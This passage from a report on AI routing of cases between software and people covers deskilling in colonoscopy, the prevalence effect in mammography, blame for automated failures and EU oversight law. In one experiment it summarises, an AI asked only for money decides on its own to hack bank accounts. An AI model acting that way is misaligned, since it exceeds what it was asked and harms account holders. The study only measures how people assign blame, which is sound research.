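The study was observational, and a lot else changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. Detection also fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, as would be expected if their earlier results had been partly luck. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but adjustment can't remove unrecorded influences.

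The result is harder to interpret because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Relying on AI may have made them less careful even when they had it. But a busier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas would also lower detection rates both with and without AI, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

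In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
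| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, though, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues also note that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The harm may come from a habit that fades once the AI is gone.

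A Japanese study fits that explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a hospital that had AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, though ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that the rate of invasive cancers found was more than twice as high without AI as with it, perhaps because the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, the share of procedures in which doctors find any adenoma is a poor measure of skill.

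The Polish fall therefore remains unconfirmed. Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put their attention elsewhere, such as on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

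All this evidence concerns AI assistance, so it bears only indirectly on allocation. The doctors still did every colonoscopy, and no software chose their patients. If the Polish result is real, it probably reflects a change in attention more than lost practice, since doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. An adjuster who receives referrals without AI advice might escape that problem, because there are no marks on a screen to rely on. But the adjuster gets no practice on the claims the AI keeps, which could harm their skill more over several years.

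### Rare things are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters here because routing changes how common disease or fraud is among the cases a person sees.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether breast radiologists at a US hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 added mammograms in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference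 could be chance.

The radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues reply that they would expect people to try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. The pattern also matches earlier laboratory experiments, in which people searching for something rare gave up sooner and were less willing to report an ambiguous image.

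Some of that caution is reasonable. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in mammograms with cancer as in those without. If 3 in 1,000 women on a list have cancer, a woman with such a shadow has about a 3% chance of having it. On a list where 5% of women have cancer, her chance is about 34%, so a radiologist should recall women more readily from that list. But a habit formed on one list may persist on another, for example when the software fails and radiologists go back to reading unsorted mammograms.

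The prevalence effect predicts that a radiologist who reads only low-risk mammograms will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. In a design like MASAI's, no second reader would catch those misses. A radiologist who reads only high-risk mammograms should miss fewer cancers but recall more healthy women. Likewise, an adjuster who sees only suspicious claims would probably catch more fraud but accuse more honest customers.

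The closest study to a direct test covers only the high-risk list. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave three Swedish radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, other radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The new readers, working without AI, caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Nobody had told them how many cancers to expect, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed that cancer was common in this set and adjusted.

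The size of that shift is a poor guide to practice because the readers had no earlier images for comparison and a real high-risk list would contain far fewer cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues predict the opposite shift on low-risk lists but did not test it. Eisemann and colleagues measured short reading times for mammograms tagged normal, but this is only weak evidence of that opposite shift, since clear images are also quicker to read.

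The effect could even favor routing. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that reading mostly normal images may itself increase the risk of missing an abnormality, which would be a reason to stop giving readers normal images altogether. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that routing could make readers more alert on high-risk lists and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how many cancers the software leaves on the low-risk list and whether anyone still reads that list.

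### Learning without the easy cases

Bainbridge observed that people come to understand a process by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they soon forget classroom instruction without such practice. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". The next generation would not have those skills. An insurer could likewise route claims for a decade and notice a problem only when its experienced adjusters retire.

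Easy cases, which usually have a clear answer, teach a beginner what an ordinary case looks like. They also give the beginner many cases to practice on. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that estimated that adequate adenoma detection requires experience with 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients. If software took over nine-tenths of the cases in a field with similar requirements, a trainee who now needs one year to see enough cases would need ten.

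It isn't clear that help from an AI replaces that practice. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but the gain did not clearly last after the AI was taken away. In another letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to look for the AI's marks instead of polyps.

Some skills can be lost safely, however. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. His reply is fair where the technology can handle its own failures. Until it can, somebody has to be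 able to handle them, and an insurer needs people who can recognize a wrong decision among the claims its AI settles.

### Separating allocation from assistance

Research on AI and skill is still thin. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned recent AI tools, and those relied heavily on self-reports. None of the colonoscopy or mammography studies above isolates the effect of allocation on skill.

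An insurer could test how AI case selection affects its adjusters' skill by randomly dividing them into three groups, none of which sees AI advice. The first group would handle every kind of claim as before. The second would handle a tenth as many claims, picked at random, and the third would handle the same number as the second, picked by the AI for difficulty. Comparing the first two groups would show how less practice affects skill, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the changed mix. Each group would need both beginners and experienced adjusters, and everyone would fill spare time with the same other work.

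Before the experiment and a year into it, all the adjusters would judge the same ordinary mix of past claims with known outcomes. The researchers would count wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately. If both rose, the adjusters would have lost ability, but if one rose while the other fell, they might only have become stricter or more lenient. Another test after a month of normal work would show whether the change was temporary.

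### The price of practice

An insurer can keep its adjusters in practice by sending them some claims the AI would have kept. The expected loss in correct decisions, like the gain from referral, depends on the gap in accuracy. It equals the number of practice claims times the AI's lead over the adjuster on them. In the example of 1,000 claims, the AI keeps 900 and gets about 94% of them right, while the adjuster would get about 86% right. Sending the adjuster 50 of those claims at random would therefore reduce the total number of correct decisions by about four, from about 924 to 920. At $10 a review and $200 a mistake, this would cost about $1,300, roughly a third of the $3,800 that routing saved. If the accuracy gap were 20 points instead of eight, the same 50 claims would result in ten fewer correct decisions.

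That gives the adjuster some practice but barely changes the mix of claims. The AI would still have got 35% of the adjuster's claims wrong, compared with 10% of all claims. Lowering the adjuster's figure to 20% would take about 208 practice claims and lose about 17 correct decisions, most of the 24 that routing gained.

Rotation deals with the mix of claims better. Each adjuster could spend one week in ten on unsorted claims, much as Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Each claim the AI would have kept costs the same as before, but the adjuster sees a normal mix for a whole week. A beginner could stay on unsorted claims for months.

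The insurer can also use random practice claims to check whether adjusters are losing skill, which it has to know to set its threshold. Fifty claims would measure their accuracy only to within about ten percentage points, but fifty a month for a year would narrow that to about three.

For doctors who work with AI assistance, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off and checking performance separately with and without it. Here too, the risk to patients depends on how much the AI helps. At the Polish centers, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 with AI than without it in the same months, so on an unassisted day they might miss adenomas in about three patients per 100 that they would have found with AI. AI made no measurable difference for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they would miss few or no additional adenomas on unassisted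 days.

As the AI improves, letting people practice on real cases means losing more accuracy, because the gap between the AI and the person widens. Bainbridge similarly noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. To avoid much of this loss of accuracy, an insurer could slip past claims with known outcomes into an adjuster's normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and give feedback at once. These claims take up the adjuster's time, but a mistake on one harms no customer.

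## Who is blamed when the machine sends a case the wrong way

An adjuster who is out of practice because software takes most of the claims may still be blamed for a mistake on one of the few that remain. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens in automated systems generally. The term compares a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

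Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored filters that kept clogging and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

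Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The stall warning also misled the crew, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Two of the three pilots had mostly flown aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still led with the pilots' failure.

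In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash, faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on the causes. The technicians also had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned.

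Elish chose these cases to illustrate moral crumple zones, so they don't show how common such zones are. The people in them were also partly at fault, as the pilots were for stalling the plane, but Elish argues that their share of the blame was much larger than their share of the control.

### One misrouted claim

Routing adds a step to Elish's cases, because software also determines which person is nearest to the failure. Suppose an insurer's software estimates the chance that a claim involves structural damage. Claims at 10% or more go to a specialist, who inspects the house, and a general adjuster settles the rest from photographs in about eight minutes each. A claim for a cracked wall scores 7%, so it goes to the general adjuster, who approves $900 for plaster. Two months later the wall collapses and injures the homeowner, at a cost of $100,000.

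The claims manager had earlier raised the threshold from 5% to 10% because the specialists had a backlog, and an update from the software's vendor had cut this claim's score from 12% to 7%. If either change had not been made, a specialist would have inspected the wall.

The general adjuster is the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the decision. A fair judgment depends on what a careful adjuster could have seen in those photographs in eight minutes. If the crack clearly ran through the brick, the adjuster deserves some blame. If it looked like a crack in the plaster, the low score may have made the mistake more likely. Michael Bernstein, who studies radiologists' use of AI, told AJMC (2026) that an AI's mistakes can lead radiologists into errors on cases they would have got right alone.

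The specialist never saw the claim and had no control over it. They could still be blamed if the insurer's job descriptions make specialists responsible for all structural damage. That would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone, unless the specialist had noticed that claims for brick houses had stopped arriving and told nobody.

The claims manager controlled the rule, but one collapse doesn't prove that the rule was bad, because almost any threshold lets some structural damage through. A fairer test is whether the threshold suited the average cost of missed damage. Suppose an inspection costs $300 and always finds the damage, and the general adjuster always misses it. A threshold of 10% then makes sense only if missed damage costs about $3,000 on average, and the old threshold of 5% only if it costs about $6,000. If the true average is $20,000, the threshold should have been 1.5%, so the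 old one was already too high and the manager raised it further. If a director had refused to pay for more specialists, the director deserves some of the blame.

The vendor controlled the scores. Its responsibility depends on whether it tested the update on brick houses and warned the insurer about the results. If it gave that warning and the insurer installed the update without first rerunning past claims, the insurer bears most of the blame. Professionals disagree about how to divide such blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% preferred to share responsibility between the radiologist and the manufacturer.

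### Experiments on blame

No experiment seems to have tested whom people blame when an AI chooses who handles a case. The closest is *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Participants read about a person and an AI that together caused a theft from bank accounts, then rated each one's blame from 0 to 100. When the person ordered the AI to hack the accounts, the person scored 87 and the AI 47. When the person only asked for money and the AI decided to hack, the person scored 50 and the AI 74.

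Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. Participants now judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the AI had specifically ordered the hacking. So people seem to blame a human who gives orders to a machine more than a machine that gives orders to a human. That is bad news for the general adjuster, although the person in the story knew that hacking was wrong, while the adjuster made an honest mistake. When the story also included the AI's developer, participants judged the developer to be a major cause and the human user less of one, so mentioning the vendor might help the adjuster.

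People who hand work to a machine may escape some blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants at a German university could do a task themselves or delegate it to another participant or a machine. The study measured blame by the rewards they received afterwards. Delegating to a machine shielded them from blame for a bad outcome, but delegating to a person did not. The claims manager might benefit in the same way, although he or she chose a rule for thousands of claims rather than delegating one task.

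A court can't make an AI pay, so any blame that jurors would put on it has to go elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a loss of data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on which of several reasonable counting methods is used.

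In the example, such jurors might decide that the homeowner should have reported that the crack was growing. They might still blame the insurer too. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

### Disagreeing with a machine that was right

Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how an AI's findings affect a professional's liability in a randomized study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality. One group of 652 read about a brain bleed and another of 682 about a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants in each group were told about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist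 misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each condition.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

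The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient rose by almost 17 percentage points. When the AI had missed it too, there was no clear difference. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in both situations, though less in the cancer case. Participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other.

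This suggests that blame may depend on how the software scored a case. The general adjuster received a low-scoring claim, so they resemble the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Jurors might be lenient if they heard that the software rarely overlooks structural damage. The same could apply to the single radiologist who reads a low-scoring mammogram in Sweden, although none of these participants had to consider that a second reader had been removed. Jurors would probably be harsher on a specialist who received a high-scoring claim and wrongly found the wall safe.

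Blame also depends on the order of work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 participants, in which an AI flagged a scan and the radiologist wrongly cleared it. Nearly 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. But a second reading takes time and may protect the radiologist more than the patient. Baird warns that radiologists have reasons not to contradict an AI, and that patients then go through unnecessary tests.

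Doctors judge each other in a similar way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians to rate a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose for a patient who was later harmed. In two versions, the doctor gave the same non-standard dose, once on an AI's advice and once against it. Americans rated the choice as more reasonable when the doctor followed the AI's advice (5.16 versus 4.74 on a scale from 1 to 7). German physicians did too, but German laypeople saw no clear difference. The physicians' view matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The ratings date from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

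### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organization chart. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that people find fewer errors in a document when they think an AI employee wrote it, and that they blame the AI for mistakes. BCG, the consulting firm that helped run the research, puts the drop at 18% in its summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The effect appeared only in a minority of the managers, which neither account mentions.

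The study behind both is *Putting AI on the Org Chart* by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Their experiment produced usable results from 813 of them. The managers had 20 minutes to check five documents that contained deliberate errors. Some believed they had produced the documents with an AI tool, some that the documents came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and some that they came from a human employee called Alex.

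In a March 2026 draft, Wiles and colleagues found no significant difference on average in any main outcome between managers who had the AI presented as ALEX-3 and those who had it presented as a tool. Differences did appear among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the organization chart, about 23% of those surveyed. In this group, managers given ALEX-3 scored 16% lower on a measure of how accurately they found errors. They assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about eight more to the AI. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to request another reviewer, from a base of 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, reports that the effects were limited to these companies.

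If the same 23% applies to the experiment, only about 60 such managers saw each version, so the results need repeating, especially the shift in responsibility, which is the least certain. The extra requests for review were more than a way of passing the buck, which is how one of the researchers described them to Rogelberg. These managers had found fewer errors, and their requests matched their need for help better than those of managers who thought they were using a tool.

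An insurer should still be careful about introducing its routing software to adjusters as a colleague. The general adjuster might assume that "Alex" had already considered whether the wall was safe, when the software had only given it a score.

### What a log can settle

Supporters of machine routing can reply that it makes blame easier to assign fairly. A supervisor who assigns claims may leave no record of why a claim for a cracked wall went to a general adjuster, and may not remember. Software can record the score, threshold, software version and time of every decision. Investigators could also rerun a year of past claims with the old threshold and software version and count how many would have gone to a specialist, which they can't do with a supervisor's judgment.

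This is a real advantage, but good records don't prevent a moral crumple zone. Investigators recovered Flight 447's flight recorders and listed several causes, including the design of the warnings, but the headlines still focused on the pilots. Records can even increase the blame on the nearest person. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store an AI's findings with the images. A lawyer could use those findings to show that the AI had found what the radiologist missed, which is the situation jurors judged most harshly.

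An ordinary routing log would have the same bias. It would show the adjuster's eight minutes in detail, but not the manager's reasons for raising the threshold. The insurer should record changes to the rule as carefully as decisions on claims, including who proposed each change, what evidence they had and who objected. Even then, investigators would have to find out who could have changed the rule and didn't. If the specialists had asked for a lower threshold and a director had refused for lack of money, the director had more control over the outcome than anyone whose name appears on the claim.

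### Three ways to move the blame

The first proposal is to make whoever sets the policy liable for it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so a victim could collect full compensation from any one of them. Suppose courts applied this to routing software and found the vendor 70% at fault for the homeowner's $100,000 loss and the insurer 30%, but the vendor was bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the homeowner would get $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the insurer would have to pay the full $100,000, which would give it a strong reason to test updates. In certain discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law instead divides fault between developers and deployers by their shares.

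This proposal would not help victims when jurors shift blame onto them. If jurors found the homeowner 20% at fault, the homeowner would lose $20,000 under either rule. It would also do little for the adjuster, since employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes and the adjuster's main risk is losing a job or a reputation. Wiles's advice to Dunham, that every AI agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does, is more useful against that risk. In the example, the owner would be the claims manager. But an owner who can't refuse an update or hire another specialist would take the blame for mistakes they had little power to prevent.

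A second proposal is a right to send cases back. The general adjuster could have returned the cracked wall with a note that it needed an inspection, and the manager would have learned from a run of such notes about brick houses that the scores had changed. But something has to discourage adjusters from overusing the right. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, about 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for another reviewer when it was free, and about 45% when an unnecessary request cost them money. If adjusters returned 98% of their claims, the specialists would have a far worse backlog than before. Requiring a sentence of explanation might be enough. The right could also hurt an adjuster who didn't use it, because a lawyer could ask why they kept a claim they were free to return.

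The third proposal is to match people's time and information to their responsibilities. If the general adjuster is responsible for noticing structural damage, they need the software's score, its error rate and more than eight minutes. Raising the time to 20 minutes would take 200 extra hours per 1,000 claims, and the insurer might do better to spend the money for those hours on inspections. Alternatively, the insurer could reduce the adjuster's responsibility to fit the eight minutes. The adjuster would then answer only for the price of the repair, and the claims manager would answer for the decision not to inspect the wall.

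## What the law requires when a machine allocates work

The law limits how an insurer may use software to assign claims to people, but no major law sets a general rule on whether people or machines should allocate work. European law comes closest, with rules on software that assigns tasks based on information about each worker, on important decisions made without human involvement, and on apps that assign jobs to drivers and couriers. California's newest law on automated management covers discipline and firing but not the assignment of work.

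### Human oversight under the AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems. Point 4, on employment, includes software used "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", as well as software for hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

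These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready.

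Article 14 requires developers to build systems that a person can oversee. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text with a summary, the aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights while the system runs. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

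Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. The organization must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work.

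If an insurer's router counted as high-risk, its vendor would have to make allocations reversible, and the insurer would have to give someone the power to reverse them. A claims manager who couldn't refuse a bad update might lack the authority that Article 26 requires. But neither duty requires a person to check every allocation. The Act specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to these rules, notes exceptions for some uses in policing and border control.

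### Does a router count as high-risk?

The legal requirements depend mainly on what information the router uses about the people it sends work to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat punctuality, response times and performance ratings as behavior or personal traits. Availability, location and a required professional license are neutral criteria that do not bring a system under this part of the high-risk list. The examples are about dividing work among people, not between people and an AI, so applying them to an insurer's router takes some inference.

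| How the router allocates claims | High-risk under the task-allocation rule? |
|---|---|
| Refers a claim to any free adjuster when the AI's confidence is below 80% | Probably not |
| Sends structural damage to adjusters with an engineering license | Probably not |
| Predicts from pooled records whether a typical adjuster would be right | Unclear, but probably not |
| Predicts from each adjuster's own record who would be right | Probably |
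| Gives fewer claims to adjusters who often send them back | Probably |

So a router that sorts cases purely by content seems to fall outside the rule. Learning to defer, which compares the machine's chance of being right with a person's, can fall inside or outside it. Mozannar and Sontag's photograph test pooled many people's answers, so a workplace version might fall outside. If an insurer improved its router by learning each adjuster's strengths, the router would probably fall under the rule.

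The European Commission justifies the rule partly by its effect on careers. Complex or visible assignments can lead to promotion, while repetitive ones can hold a worker back. Software that relies on individual behavior may also disadvantage certain groups. These are good reasons to regulate unequal treatment among adjusters, but the rule would not cover a content-based router that kept all the instructive claims for the AI and left every adjuster with dull ones. Such a router could harm careers too, but it would treat all the adjusters alike.

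An insurer can't avoid the classification by adding a human sign-off. Splitting the scoring and the assignment into separate programs doesn't avoid it either, because the draft assesses connected systems as a whole. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Predicting how accurate a particular adjuster will be is very likely profiling. Using AI to track each adjuster's accuracy could also be high-risk in its own right, as a way of monitoring performance.

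A content-based router may still be high-risk because of what the cases are about, such as applications for essential public benefits. Under the draft, a preparatory step in handling these applications stays exempt only if it doesn't materially influence how officials examine an individual application. Software that determines whether an official reads an application would have trouble passing that test. In medicine, Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the Omnibus kept AI-enabled medical devices under the high-risk rules. Software that scores mammograms would therefore probably be high-risk even if it used no data about the radiologists. Home insurance is not on the list, so a home insurer's content-based router might have no high-risk duties.

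The draft is not law, and courts may read the Act differently. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly agreed. In both cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

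An AI that refuses insurance claims by itself therefore needs to fit one of the exceptions, and claimants need a way to reach a person. It is less clear whether routing a claim is also such a decision. The most relevant ruling concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA supplied a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender would usually be unable to give one and the agency would not have to.

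Suppose an insurer's adjusters refuse nearly every claim that the software marks as suspicious. Under the court's reasoning in SCHUFA, the mark could be the real decision, even though a person signs each refusal. A score that only determines which adjuster reads a claim affects the outcome less directly. It would probably count as a decision only if being sent to a particular adjuster led almost automatically to refusal, and the ruling does not settle that question.

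A more direct precedent for workers came in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on requests from drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, who wanted to know how software managed them. The court treated the automated assignment of rides as a decision that Article 22 covers, disagreeing with a lower court's 2021 finding that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough. The companies therefore had to give drivers meaningful information about how the software assigned rides, and could not refuse simply by calling that information a trade secret. In a related case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, the court considered the company's human review little more than symbolic.

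The drivers had asked for information, and the rulings did not ban automated ride assignment or require a dispatcher to approve each ride. A company could still argue that automated assignment was necessary for its contract with the drivers. The reasoning also applies imperfectly to insurance adjusters. An adjuster paid per claim could argue, as a driver could, that the software controlled their income, but one on a fixed salary would have to show some other significant effect, such as losing the cases that lead to promotion.

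### What platform workers can demand

The EU wrote more specific rules for the about 43 million people who find work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers software that supports decisions about who gets which assignments, as well as software that makes them. A company therefore can't avoid these rules by having a person approve what the software proposes, as it might avoid Article 22.

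A platform must tell workers the main factors its software uses to assign work and how important each one is. At least every two years, it must evaluate how the software's decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. It must also have enough trained staff with the authority to override the software. A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision and then for a review, and the platform must reply to the review request within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

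Software may still assign each ride or delivery, but only a person may suspend or close a worker's account or make another equally harmful decision. A platform might therefore be breaking the rules if its software gave a courier almost no deliveries, even without formally suspending them. The directive does not define how few deliveries would count as equal harm.

An insurer with salaried adjusters is not a platform in this sense, so the directive would not cover its router. The directive could apply when an AI agent finds a roof inspector through an app, because the company running the app organizes paid work for individuals.

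A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until December 2, 2026 to pass them. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that the other 23 had missed it. On December 1, Simet and Bacciarelli had found that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia were finished and that about half of the other 24 were debating bills. The fourth country was apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian news report.

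Germany's upper house was still urging the government to present a draft bill that autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, *Employees without Employers*, 2026). Poland had not passed a law either (Interia, *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary*, 2026). Couriers in these countries generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their parliaments pass laws implementing it, but they can already use the GDPR.

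### Laws that fix the number of readers

In breast screening, some countries go beyond requiring oversight and set the division of work themselves. Germany's national screening rules require two doctors to read every mammogram independently, so a German program could not adopt MASAI's single readings as routine care, however good the software was. PRAIM could run at German sites because it kept both readers.

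France's screening program requires a second radiologist to read the mammograms that the first one judged normal, while women with suspicious images go on to further tests. The MASAI trial did nearly the opposite, giving a second reader to the mammograms with the highest scores. Under the French rule, radiologists must do many second readings for each cancer they find, because they are rereading the images most likely to be healthy. But a second radiologist always checks the mammograms that the first one wrongly cleared.

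In the United States, federal quality standards for mammography require a qualified physician to interpret each examination, but don't require a second physician to do so. The Spanish design, which leaves most mammograms unread, would conflict with the rules in all three countries.

An inspector can enforce rules like these by counting readers, without understanding the software. The rules stop a hospital short of money from quietly raising a threshold until hardly anyone gets a second reading. They can also protect doctors' skill. German screening doctors must read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year, which would be harder if software took over half of the readings. But a fixed number can outlast the evidence for it. A law that requires two readers for everyone, for example, prevents a program from acting on MASAI's results. To avoid this, lawmakers could let a health authority approve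 a different number of readers after a trial, with a limit on interval cancers.

### California regulates firing but says little about assigning

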